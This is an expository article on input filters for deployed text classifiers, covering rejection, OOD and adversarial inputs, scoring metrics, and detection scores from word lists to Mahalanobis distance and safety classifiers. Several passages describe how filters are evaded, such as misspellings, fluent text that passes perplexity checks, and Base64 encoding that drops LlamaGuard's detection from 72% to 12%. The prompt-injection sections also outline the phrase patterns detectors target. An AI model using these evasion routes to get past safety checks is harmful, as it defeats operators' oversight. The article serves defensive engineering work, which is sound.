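# Input filters for deployed text classifiers: detection, cost and evasion

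## What an input filter does and how it is scored

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, a topic, or a mood. An operator places an input filter around this classifier, called the protected classifier, to decide whether a text may reach it or whether anyone may rely on the label it assigns. A filter contains one or more checks, each consisting of a score (a number for how suspicious the text looks) and a threshold. A single-criterion filter uses one score, while a multi-criterion filter combines two or more different scores with a fixed rule or a learned formula.

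Filters exist because an ordinary classifier labels every text it receives and has no option for "none of these". Suppose a publisher uses a classifier to sort incoming articles into four topics: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. For each text, the classifier computes four numbers, the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and the topic with the highest probability becomes the label. The classifier will therefore assign one of these topics to a poem about autumn, a recipe in Portuguese, a page of insults, or a company report in which someone has altered a few letters to mislead it, and the probability of that topic may well be high.

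Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey, write the remedy as a function *m* that joins a predictor *h* to a rejector *r*:

*m*(*x*) = ∅ if *r*(*x*) ≤ 0, and *m*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) otherwise,

where ∅ stands for "no prediction". They trace the idea to two papers of 1970, one by Chow and one by Hellman. A second root is novelty detection, which mattered to radar engineers in the Cold War because an odd reflection could mean a new type of aircraft. The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" is much younger. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, who used the classifier's own top probability as the score.

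### Out-of-distribution, unsafe and adversarial inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such as the poem, differs from the training data in source, topic, language or style. It is near-OOD if the difference is small, as with a magazine essay on economic history, and far-OOD if the difference is large, as with the Portuguese recipe.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide OOD texts further. They treat a text as a combination of semantic features φ_s, which carry information about the label, and background features φ_b, which do not. Formally, p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b) for every label y, while p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s). A tweet about last night's football match is mostly a background shift, because its length and style are new but it still contains the words that mark it as Sports. The classifier may therefore label it correctly. A gardening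 column is a semantic shift, because it belongs to a class that the classifier does not have. Arora et al. leave out texts meant for a different task, reasoning that users usually know what a model is for. That assumption is reasonable for an internal tool but less so for an open web form.

The training distribution has no sharp boundary. Suppose a model has seen only Science and Technology articles, and Business counts as the unfamiliar topic. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that a Business article about a telecom network or a software release then reads much like the familiar material. Accepting such an article counts as an error when the filter is scored, though few editors would consider it a mistake.

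An unsafe input breaks the operator's content policy, such as a message that threatens a reporter. An adversarial input is one that someone deliberately altered to make the classifier or the filter err. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for text, which is an edit that preserves the meaning and the true label but changes the prediction, such as "plcae" for "place" or a well-chosen synonym. An attack is filter-aware if the attacker designs the edit with both the filter and the classifier in mind.

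None of these properties implies another, as some inputs to the news classifier show:

| Input | OOD | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about autumn | yes | no | no |
| A match report in ordinary newspaper style that contains a racial slur | no | yes | no |
| A company report with two synonyms swapped in so that its label becomes Sports | no | no | yes |
| A threat in Portuguese slang, respelt so that a word list misses it | yes | yes | yes |

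The entry for the company report depends on how OOD is defined. Li and colleagues treat adversarial text as a kind of distribution shift, drawn from a new distribution close to the original, so they count every adversarial input as OOD. This definition lets one framework cover several lines of research, but it obscures a practical difference for people who build filters. A check that measures distance from the training data gets a strong signal from the poem and a very weak one from a company report with two changed words.

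Another view is that a filter should catch the classifier's mistakes, whatever their source. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) calls inputs out-of-model-scope when the classifier's prediction differs from the true label. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey about cars, drones and robots, argues for the same view because OOD data are not always dangerous and in-distribution data are not always safe. The same filter can score differently depending on which view a test adopts. If the filter rejects the football tweet, an OOD test records a success, but a test of classifier mistakes records a false alarm, provided that the classifier would have answered Sports. If the filter rejects an ordinary article about a football club's share issue that the classifier wrongly labels Sports, the OOD test records a false alarm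 and the test of classifier mistakes records a success. Below, "bad" means whatever a given test counts as worth rejecting, and "good" means the rest.

### Where a check can sit

A check can work on the raw text before the classifier runs. It might test the language, the length, the presence of banned terms, or the probability that a small language model assigns to the wording. A check can also use the classifier's output probabilities or its internal state, meaning the lists of numbers that a neural network computes in its hidden layers as it turns text into a label.

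Only a check on the raw text can save all of the classifier's computation, because a check on a hidden layer has to wait until the classifier has computed that layer, and a check on the output needs a complete run. Accepted texts still go through both the check and the classifier. If the check takes a tenth as much computation as the classifier, the filter has to reject more than a tenth of all traffic to reduce total computation.

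Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate check also works with any predictor and that an operator can add it to a classifier already in service. However, it has no information about the classifier's weak spots. They distinguish novelty rejection, for texts too unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for texts in a region where the classifier cannot recover the right label. The poem calls for novelty rejection. The article about the share issue calls for ambiguity rejection, because two editors might label it differently and more training data would not settle the matter. A check that compares the text only with the training data can detect that the poem is unusual but not that the article is ambiguous, whereas the classifier's output may show nearly equal scores for Sports and Business. Ferreira and colleagues similarly recommend input monitoring where the permitted domain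 is clear and the model is reliable inside it.

Some designs build rejection into the classifier instead of using a separate filter, for instance by adding a fifth label, "other". Training the classifier and rejector together can adapt both to the task, but according to Ferreira and colleagues, any change to the rejector then requires retraining the whole model.

An operator can also combine checks from several places. In a cascade, the check that needs the least computation runs first, and only the texts it leaves undecided go on to the next.

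Many input filters are now safety classifiers, trained models that read a user's prompt to a large language model and block it if it breaks the content policy. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) includes these guardrails in its review of methods for monitoring a system while it runs. A safety classifier is also a text classifier, with its own training data and a fixed list of labels, "safe" and "unsafe". It assigns one of those labels even to a prompt in a language missing from its training data, so a further filter can be used to protect it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) includes toxicity detectors and classifiers for misaligned language-model output among the models to protect. A detection rate for "a filter on prompts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model the filter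 protected and which inputs counted as bad.

### What follows a rejection

The simplest response is to refuse the input, either by returning no label or by telling the user that the system cannot process the text. The publisher might instead send the text to an editor or to a fallback model, such as a slower classifier with more topics or one that handles many languages. Arora and colleagues add the option of gathering more information, which for a news desk could mean asking the sender which section the article is for. Sometimes the system can repair the input and try again. Ferreira and colleagues describe this for images, where software removes fog or noise before a second attempt. The nearest equivalent for text would be a spelling corrector or a translation step.

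The right response to a rejected text depends on why the filter rejected it. Translating the Portuguese recipe and running the classifier again only produces an English recipe with a wrong label. Ferreira and colleagues argue that, for novel inputs in general, recovery should not rely on a better estimate of the correct answer, because none of the available answers is correct. A larger classifier with the same four labels would also mislabel the recipe, but it might do very well with the altered company report.

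The response also determines how much harm a false alarm does. Sending a good article to an editor takes a minute or two of the editor's time, while refusing it may lose the publisher a contributor. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a comparable case from fraud prevention, where more false alarms can be acceptable if the response is a callback before a large money transfer than if it is blocking routine calls. Operators can also keep the rejected texts, have people label them, and use them to retrain the classifier or adjust the filter, though this only helps with later texts.

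### The measures

Researchers score a filter by running it on texts already labeled good or bad. With bad inputs as the positive class, this gives four counts: bad inputs flagged (true positives, TP), bad inputs missed (false negatives, FN), good inputs flagged (false positives, FP) and good inputs accepted (true negatives, TN). The basic measures are ratios of these counts.

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad inputs that the filter flags. Other names are true-positive rate and recall.
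- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of good inputs that the filter flags, or false-positive rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged inputs that really are bad.
- F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), the harmonic mean of the two. It is high only if both are high.

All of these depend on the threshold. A lower threshold flags more texts, which raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. An operator often sets the threshold using a calibration set of held-out good inputs, for example so that 5% of them exceed it. This controls the false-alarm rate on similar traffic but not the detection rate.

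Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a random bad input gets a higher suspicion score than a random good one. Suppose three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad input has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC describes a ranking over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, and it does not measure how many false alarms a usable threshold will produce.

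FPR@95 describes a single point on the curve, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of bad inputs. Lower is better. Arora and colleagues call this FAR95. Much of the literature swaps the classes and treats in-distribution inputs as positive, including Liang, Li and Srikant's *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and, more recently, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Their "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs the filter accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

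The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely. Suppose the suspicion scores of good inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of bad inputs a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. To catch 95% of the bad inputs, the filter needs a threshold of about −0.29, which also flags 61% of the good ones. If the threshold is instead set to pass 95% of the good inputs, it is about 1.64, and 25% of the bad inputs get through. A paper could report either 61% or 25% as the FPR95 of this filter. The AUROC is 0.91 in both cases, because swapping the classes and reversing the direction of the score together does not change it.

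### Why most alarms can be wrong

A filter's detection rate is the share of bad inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good inputs it flags. Neither rate measures how many good or bad inputs will arrive. Suppose the news classifier receives 1,000,000 texts, of which 1% are bad, and the filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Total | Flagged | Accepted |
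|---|---|---|---|
| Bad inputs | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Good inputs | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| All inputs | 1,000,000 | 59,000 | 941,000 |

Of the 59,000 alarms, 9,500 are correct, a precision of 16%. F1 is 0.28. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad texts, the same filter at the same threshold would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.95. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of the million texts, compared with 95% for this one.

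The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. With π for the share of bad inputs in the traffic (the base rate),

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, conclude that precision is a property of the pool of inputs a detector is used on, not of the detector. The formula also shows that the false-alarm rate is the number to improve. In the example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 16% to 17%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 5% to just under 1%, and for nine in ten to be right, it has to fall to about 0.1%.

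*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to attacks. Even if the software detected every attack record and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, only about two thirds of its alarms would be right. He expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. The same worry applies to an editor with 59,000 flagged texts.

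Operators rarely know the base rate accurately, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its hypothetical example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. At a base rate of 1%, 47.6% of its interventions stop real attacks. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. Operators can also raise precision by running the check only where attacks are concentrated, such as at high-value decisions, because the base rate is higher there.

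The formula assumes that the false-alarm rate measured in a test still holds in service, but that rate depends on which good inputs the test contained. A filter for the news classifier may almost never flag an agency report but quite often flag a satirical column, so its false-alarm rate changes with the share of satire in the day's traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) ranks the mix of good inputs equally with the base rate as an influence on precision. A test with deliberately difficult good inputs will understate the filter's precision on ordinary traffic, and a test with easy ones will overstate it.

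## How a single check scores an input

A check can compute its score from the text alone or from one of several stages in a neural classifier. The classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its hidden layers turn each token into a vector. From these vectors it forms one vector for the whole text, called the embedding. The last layer then computes a number for each label, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

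In the formulas below, *x* is a text and *u*(*x*) its suspicion score, so a higher value means a more suspicious text. Many papers print the same formulas with the opposite sign, as measures of how normal a text is. Apart from a threshold, the scores have these requirements:

| Score | Access | What the operator prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | text | a list of words or patterns |
| Word-frequency classifier | text | term weights, learned from labelled good and bad texts |
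| Perplexity | text, and token probabilities from a language model | a language model, sometimes trained further on good texts |
| Low confidence | output probabilities | nothing |
| Energy | logits | nothing, or an extra training objective |
| Mahalanobis distance | embedding | class means and a covariance matrix, from good texts with class labels |
| Distance to the *k*-th nearest training text | embedding | stored embeddings of good texts |
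| Trained safety classifier | text, or a model's internal state | labelled safe and unsafe texts |

A check can take an embedding from the protected classifier if it has access to the classifier's internal state, or compute one from the text alone with a separate text encoder.

### Rules and word frequencies

The simplest checks search for listed words or patterns. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (text meant to override a language model's instructions), includes one as a lower bound. The check's patterns cover phrases that cancel earlier instructions, attempts to extract the hidden system prompt, invitations to adopt a persona, and traces of encoded text. A single match flags the prompt, so *u*(*x*) is either 0 or 1.

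*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) assembled a list of 3,963 phrases from earlier research and public attack reports, partly by varying the verbs and targets in recurring templates. It used a list because learned detectors and perplexity would have needed too much computation for more than 1.2 billion web pages. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (2025) derived its list of 550 words from data, favouring words common in harmful prompts and uncommon elsewhere. A match there only sends the prompt on for further analysis, which is sensible because word matching ignores context.

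A word-frequency classifier replaces the list with weights. It usually starts from TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which gives each term *t* in a text the value

*v*ₜ(*x*) = (1 + ln *n*ₜ) × ln(*N* / *d*ₜ),

where *n*ₜ is the number of times the term occurs in the text, *N* is the number of training texts and *d*ₜ is the number of training texts that contain the term. Absent terms get 0. With 10,000 training texts, a term that occurs in 100 of them has a rarity factor of ln 100, or 4.6, while a term that occurs in 9,900 of them has a factor of 0.01. Logistic regression then learns a weight *w*ₜ for each term and a constant *b*:

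*u*(*x*) = σ(*b* + Σₜ *w*ₜ*v*ₜ(*x*)), with σ(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*)).

Software packages calculate the rarity factor slightly differently. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses up to 20,000 terms, each a single word or a pair of adjacent words. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), which searched Telegram for offers of internet infrastructure, also caps the number of terms at 20,000. It compared TF-IDF with a keyword dictionary and found that TF-IDF had higher precision but lower recall. However, the comparison used only about 65 messages, the held-out quarter of 261 labelled messages.

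A rule misses any wording that is not on its list, including a listed word with two letters swapped. If a text contains no term from the word-frequency classifier's vocabulary, every *v*ₜ is 0 and the score is σ(*b*). A threat in Portuguese slang and a recipe in Finnish would therefore get the same score if neither contained a vocabulary term. The classifier also ignores word order except within adjacent pairs, so an article that quotes an attack can look much like the attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* accordingly treats TF-IDF as a measure of how much an attack's wording alone reveals.

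### Perplexity

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity averages these probabilities over a text of *N* tokens:

*u*(*x*) = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)).

If every token has a probability of 1/20, perplexity is 20. Arora and colleagues (2021) used perplexity under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to find out-of-distribution texts. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) first trained GPT-2 further on in-distribution texts. This matters because a general language model gives high probability to most fluent English, but one trained further on news should give less to a recipe.

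Averaging over a whole text can make a short garbled passage hard to detect. Suppose an attacker inserts ten garbled tokens, each with a probability of 1/2,000, into a text whose other tokens each have a probability of 1/20. Perplexity rises from 20 to about 32 if the text has 100 tokens, but only to about 21 if it has 1,000. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's language model, describes a windowed version of the check that averages over short stretches of text. A ten-token window over the garbled passage would have a perplexity of 2,000.

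The threshold is hard to choose because ordinary texts vary so much in perplexity. The Gemini report warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause false alarms. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the lowest threshold that accepts every original prompt. This prevents false alarms on those prompts but not on later ones. A single original prompt full of code would also raise the threshold for all other inputs.

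A perplexity check will miss unwanted text that is fluent and predictable, such as a threat in plain English or a gardening column in ordinary newspaper style. The Gemini report predicts that the check will work only against attacks that people cannot read.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better language model need not fix this. In their one-dimensional example, good inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and bad inputs one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the good inputs gives −2 and +2 the same probability, and so the same suspicion score, although almost everything near −2 is good. Its AUROC is 0.86. A very poor model that places the good inputs far to the left of 0 would rank inputs as more suspicious the further right they lie, and would reach 0.92, the best possible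 value. The relevant quantity is the ratio of a text's probability among good texts to its probability among bad texts, and the latter is usually unknown.

### Low confidence and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline of 2016 uses the probability *p*_c that the protected classifier gives to each label *c*:

*u*(*x*) = 1 − max_c *p*_c(*x*).

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, still uses this form as a baseline for images. It requires no fitting and needs only the output probabilities, so it also suits a classifier that runs on another company's servers. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2023), in *RainProof*, designed a check for text generators that likewise needs access only to their output probabilities.

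Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020. It uses the logits *z*_c:

*u*(*x*) = −*T* ln Σ_c exp(*z*_c / *T*),

where the temperature *T* is a constant, often 1. Suppose the news classifier computes the logits (4, 1, 0.5, 0) for one text. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 1.6 and 1.0, which add up to 60.0 after rounding. The top probability is therefore 54.6/60.0 = 0.91, and the energy is −ln 60.0 = −4.09. For another text the logits are (8, 5, 4.5, 4). Each is larger by 4, which multiplies every exponential by the same factor and leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The top probability is again 0.91, but the energy is −8.09. A low-confidence check cannot separate these two texts, whereas an energy check with a threshold of −6 flags the text with the smaller logits.

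The example also shows why computing energy requires access to the logits. The probabilities determine the differences between the logits but not their overall level, which energy depends on.

With *T* = 1, energy equals ln *p*_max − *z*_max, where *p*_max is the top probability and *z*_max is the largest logit. When the classifier is confident, ln *p*_max is close to 0, so energy is close to −*z*_max. Energy should therefore help detect unfamiliar texts if they produce small logits because they contain few of the features that the classifier associates with any label. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the logits only through the probabilities. For example, adding 4 to every logit of a training text does not change the loss.

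*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss that does control the energy level. It trains a small GPT-2 classifier to label prompts safe or unsafe, and penalises it when a familiar prompt has an energy above one limit or a jailbreak prompt (an attempt to talk a language model out of its safety rules) has an energy below another. This requires a collection of jailbreaks, and how far the effect carries over to new kinds of attack has to be tested. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses "energy" for a different score, derived from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a model's internal state into simpler features.

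A poem passes both checks if the classifier labels it World with high confidence and a large logit. Li and colleagues tested how common such cases are with BART, a language model. They trained it on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right on 96.3% of in-distribution texts. At a threshold that accepted 95% of those texts, the output-based checks also accepted more than 95% of texts from the SNLI dataset and more than 92% from QNLI. The checks were almost useless here, since random scores would accept 95% of texts from any dataset.

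The harm depends on the dataset. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the classifier may handle many of its texts correctly. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and those labels make little sense for it. Darrin and colleagues found a related mismatch in text generation, where an OOD detector may discard inputs that the model processes well and keep others that it doesn't.

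Low confidence also causes false alarms on ambiguous texts, such as the article about the football club's share issue, even if the training data contains many similar texts. Li and colleagues found this pattern in images that fit several labels. The classifiers were more uncertain about these images than about other in-distribution images, and the scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

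### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Distance scores compare the embedding *h*(*x*) with the embeddings of training texts. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, trace the Mahalanobis version to Lee and colleagues (2018) and give the form now in use. The operator computes the mean embedding μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together:

μ_c = (1/*N*_c) Σ_(*i* in class *c*) *h*(*x*ᵢ),

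Σ = (1/*N*) Σ_c Σ_(*i* in class *c*) (*h*(*x*ᵢ) − μ_c)(*h*(*x*ᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ.

Here *N*_c is the number of training texts in class *c* and *N* the total. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

*u*(*x*) = min_c √[(*h*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ_c)].

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance of its feature, sums the results and takes the square root, which gives √(4/4) = 1 for (2, 0) and √(4/0.25) = 4 for (0, 2). The distances differ because a deviation of 2 is one standard deviation in the first feature but four in the second. Many papers omit the square root and would report 1 and 16. This doesn't change the ranking, but a threshold set for one version does not work for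 the other.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes the general case the same way. It rotates the axes until the features are uncorrelated, then divides each squared deviation by its variance, so deviations count most in directions where training inputs hardly vary. For text, Mahalanobis distance can perform much better than Euclidean distance. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and reported an AUROC of 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for Euclidean distance.

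Fitting requires a fair number of texts. For embeddings with 768 numbers and four classes, Σ has no inverse unless there are at least 772 training texts, and a stable estimate takes many more. The method also assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Several variants try to improve the fit:

- Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the squared distance to the mean of all training inputs, under a covariance for the whole set, from the squared distance to each class.
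- Mahalanobis++, which Müller and Hein proposed in 2025, first scales every embedding to length 1.
- Janiak and colleagues divide an embedding by its length raised to a power β and choose β from in-distribution data. A β of 0 leaves the embedding as it is, and a β of 1 gives Mahalanobis++.
- Kim and Yoon add the variance of the distances to all class means. A familiar input tends to be near one mean and far from the others, while an unfamiliar one is fairly far from all of them.

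Janiak et al. and Kim and Yoon tested these variants on images, so their gains may not carry over to text.

The score will miss a bad text that differs from good ones only in a direction where good texts vary a lot, as the point (2, 0) shows. It will also miss inputs that are too close to the mean. Ganguly and colleagues found that 90% of 10,000 safe embeddings with 1,024 dimensions form a thin shell around their mean. For 1,024 independent features with variance 1, the typical distance from the mean is about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A text at a distance of 10 would be unlike anything in the training data, but it would pass because the check flags only large distances.

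Some misses come from the embedding. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. They also trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and even this "oracle" could not fully separate the harder sets. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for all feature-based scores. That claim is a little too strong, because Mahalanobis distance is a quadratic function of the embedding and can in principle separate groups that a linear classifier cannot.

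Their result on irrelevant directions is more useful in practice. Keeping only the directions that best separated one unfamiliar dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for one dataset worsened detection of others, so an operator who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive cannot choose the directions in advance.

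### Distance to the *k*-th nearest training text

Sun and colleagues (2022) avoided the assumption of bell-shaped clouds. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, apply their score to text. The operator scales every training embedding to length 1 and stores it. For a new text with scaled embedding *z*,

*u*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖,

where *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest stored embedding. The distance depends only on the angle θ between the two vectors, because ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖² = 2(1 − cos θ). A cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.45 and a cosine of 0.5 gives a distance of 1.

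This score needs no class labels and allows a class to have any shape or fall into several clusters. The value of *k* sets how many similar stored texts an input needs to count as familiar. With *k* = 10, if a publisher has only five chess columns stored, a sixth has too few close neighbours and may cause a false alarm. Any bad text with at least ten close neighbours will pass, so the filter will miss a spam message if ten copies of it slipped into the stored texts. Ganguly and colleagues extend the nearest-neighbour idea to four neighbourhood statistics from each of three encoders.

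### Fine-tuning and the choice of layer

Most text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, which developers fine-tune (train further) on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings and therefore the distances between them.

Uppaal and colleagues measured the change with RoBERTa, a pretrained model, on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of discussion posts on twenty topics. Before fine-tuning, the class means were on average only 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from its own class mean, so all the posts formed one tight cluster. Texts from other sources formed clusters elsewhere. After ordinary fine-tuning, the posts had split into separate class clusters, with the class means 91 degrees apart and a typical post 19.6 degrees from its own. The fine-tuned model assigns an unfamiliar text to one of the classes, and the text tends to end up between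 the clusters most similar to it.

Detection got worse as a result. The unfamiliar texts came from RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar posts, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 24.8% of the RTE texts with embeddings from the best fine-tuned model, and none with embeddings from the original pretrained model. Longer training reduced detection further. Under one training method, the AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten.

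The effect reverses when unfamiliar texts come from the same source as the known ones and differ only in topic. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news headlines into known and unknown categories. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.550 to 0.877 and that of the nearest-neighbour score from 0.816 to 0.925. Mahalanobis distance scored low on the pretrained embeddings because known and unknown categories lay in the same cluster.

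Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off across eight pairs of datasets. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar texts that a Mahalanobis distance check accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Embeddings | New source or style, same classes | New classes, same source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |

They attribute this to fine-tuning removing information that does not help with the task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise sentiment in short film-review sentences, averaging 19 tokens, and used long reviews, averaging 230 tokens, as the unfamiliar inputs. At several points during training, they tested how well a simple classifier could recover a sentence's length from its embedding and detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped. As sentiment accuracy rose, both abilities declined, and so did detection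 of the long reviews. Length helps distinguish the two datasets but is irrelevant to whether a review is positive.

This evidence is correlational, but an intervention supports it. Training the last layer first, then the whole model, preserves more of the original embedding. This lowered the 81.0% in the table to 60.3%, although the figure for new classes rose from 33.9% to 41.6%. The film-review pair is also easy, because a simple token counter would separate most of it.

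The right embedding therefore depends on which inputs the operator expects. A pretrained encoder suits a publisher who worries about tweets and Portuguese recipes, while a fine-tuned one is better for gardening columns in the house style. Using one model for both classification and pretrained distances is difficult. When Uppaal and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a new last layer, classification accuracy was 61%, compared with 86% after full fine-tuning. They suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. *ReMaD* (2026) instead collects statistics on the embeddings of large pretrained models and uses them for both classification and OOD detection, without fine-tuning.

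In image studies, a more accurate classifier does not necessarily have better embeddings for detection. Janiak and colleagues found that accuracy did not reliably predict detection performance across many pretrained models. Ray added a training term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster, which improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. This drop is small and comes from one network trained on one dataset.

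The embedding usually comes from the penultimate layer, just before the model computes its logits. There are several ways to reduce that layer's token vectors to one. Uppaal and colleagues use the vector of a special token at the start of the text, while Yang and colleagues average the vectors of all tokens.

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which familiar texts have two token vectors, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts have token vectors near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every text then has an average near (0, 0), so no score that uses only the average can separate the two groups. The paper's method instead learns which token vectors to weight more heavily before it measures the distance.

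Earlier layers may also help. *At the Edge of Understanding* computes Mahalanobis distance at layer 6 of GPT-2. In image classifiers, *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that some hidden layers consistently gave better energy scores than the logits. The best layer varied with the type of unfamiliar input, and the study identified it by testing on those inputs, which would not be available before a filter is deployed. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), another image study, selects and combines several layers without extra training. For text, the results on fine-tuning give a reason to try earlier layers, but they do not show which one to use.

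### A classifier trained on labelled unsafe text

All the scores that measure distance, confidence or energy can work without examples of bad text. A safety classifier learns from such examples directly. In its simplest form it is logistic regression on an embedding:

*u*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is close to 1 for unsafe texts and close to 0 for safe ones. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which guards private information in systems built on language models, fits this formula to a language model's internal state. It chooses the threshold by cross-validation, which means testing repeatedly on held-out parts of the training data. Larger versions of the check also train the encoder. *PIDS-Bench* compares fine-tuned language models such as DistilBERT with ready-made classifiers such as PromptGuard 2, which has 86 million parameters.

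The probability that a score represents depends on how training weights safe and unsafe texts. *NeuroFilter* weights the two classes equally, however many examples each has. If such a classifier fits its data perfectly, a score of 0.99 means the text is 99 times as likely among unsafe texts as among safe ones. If 1% of the texts in traffic are unsafe, the probability that this text is unsafe is only 50%.

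A trained classifier performs worst on unsafe text that shares few features with its unsafe examples. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with an image network trained to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly classed bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

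Yang and colleagues observed a similar drop in LlamaGuard, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. It flagged 72% of 100 unsafe prompts in plain language but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns readable text into a string of letters and digits.

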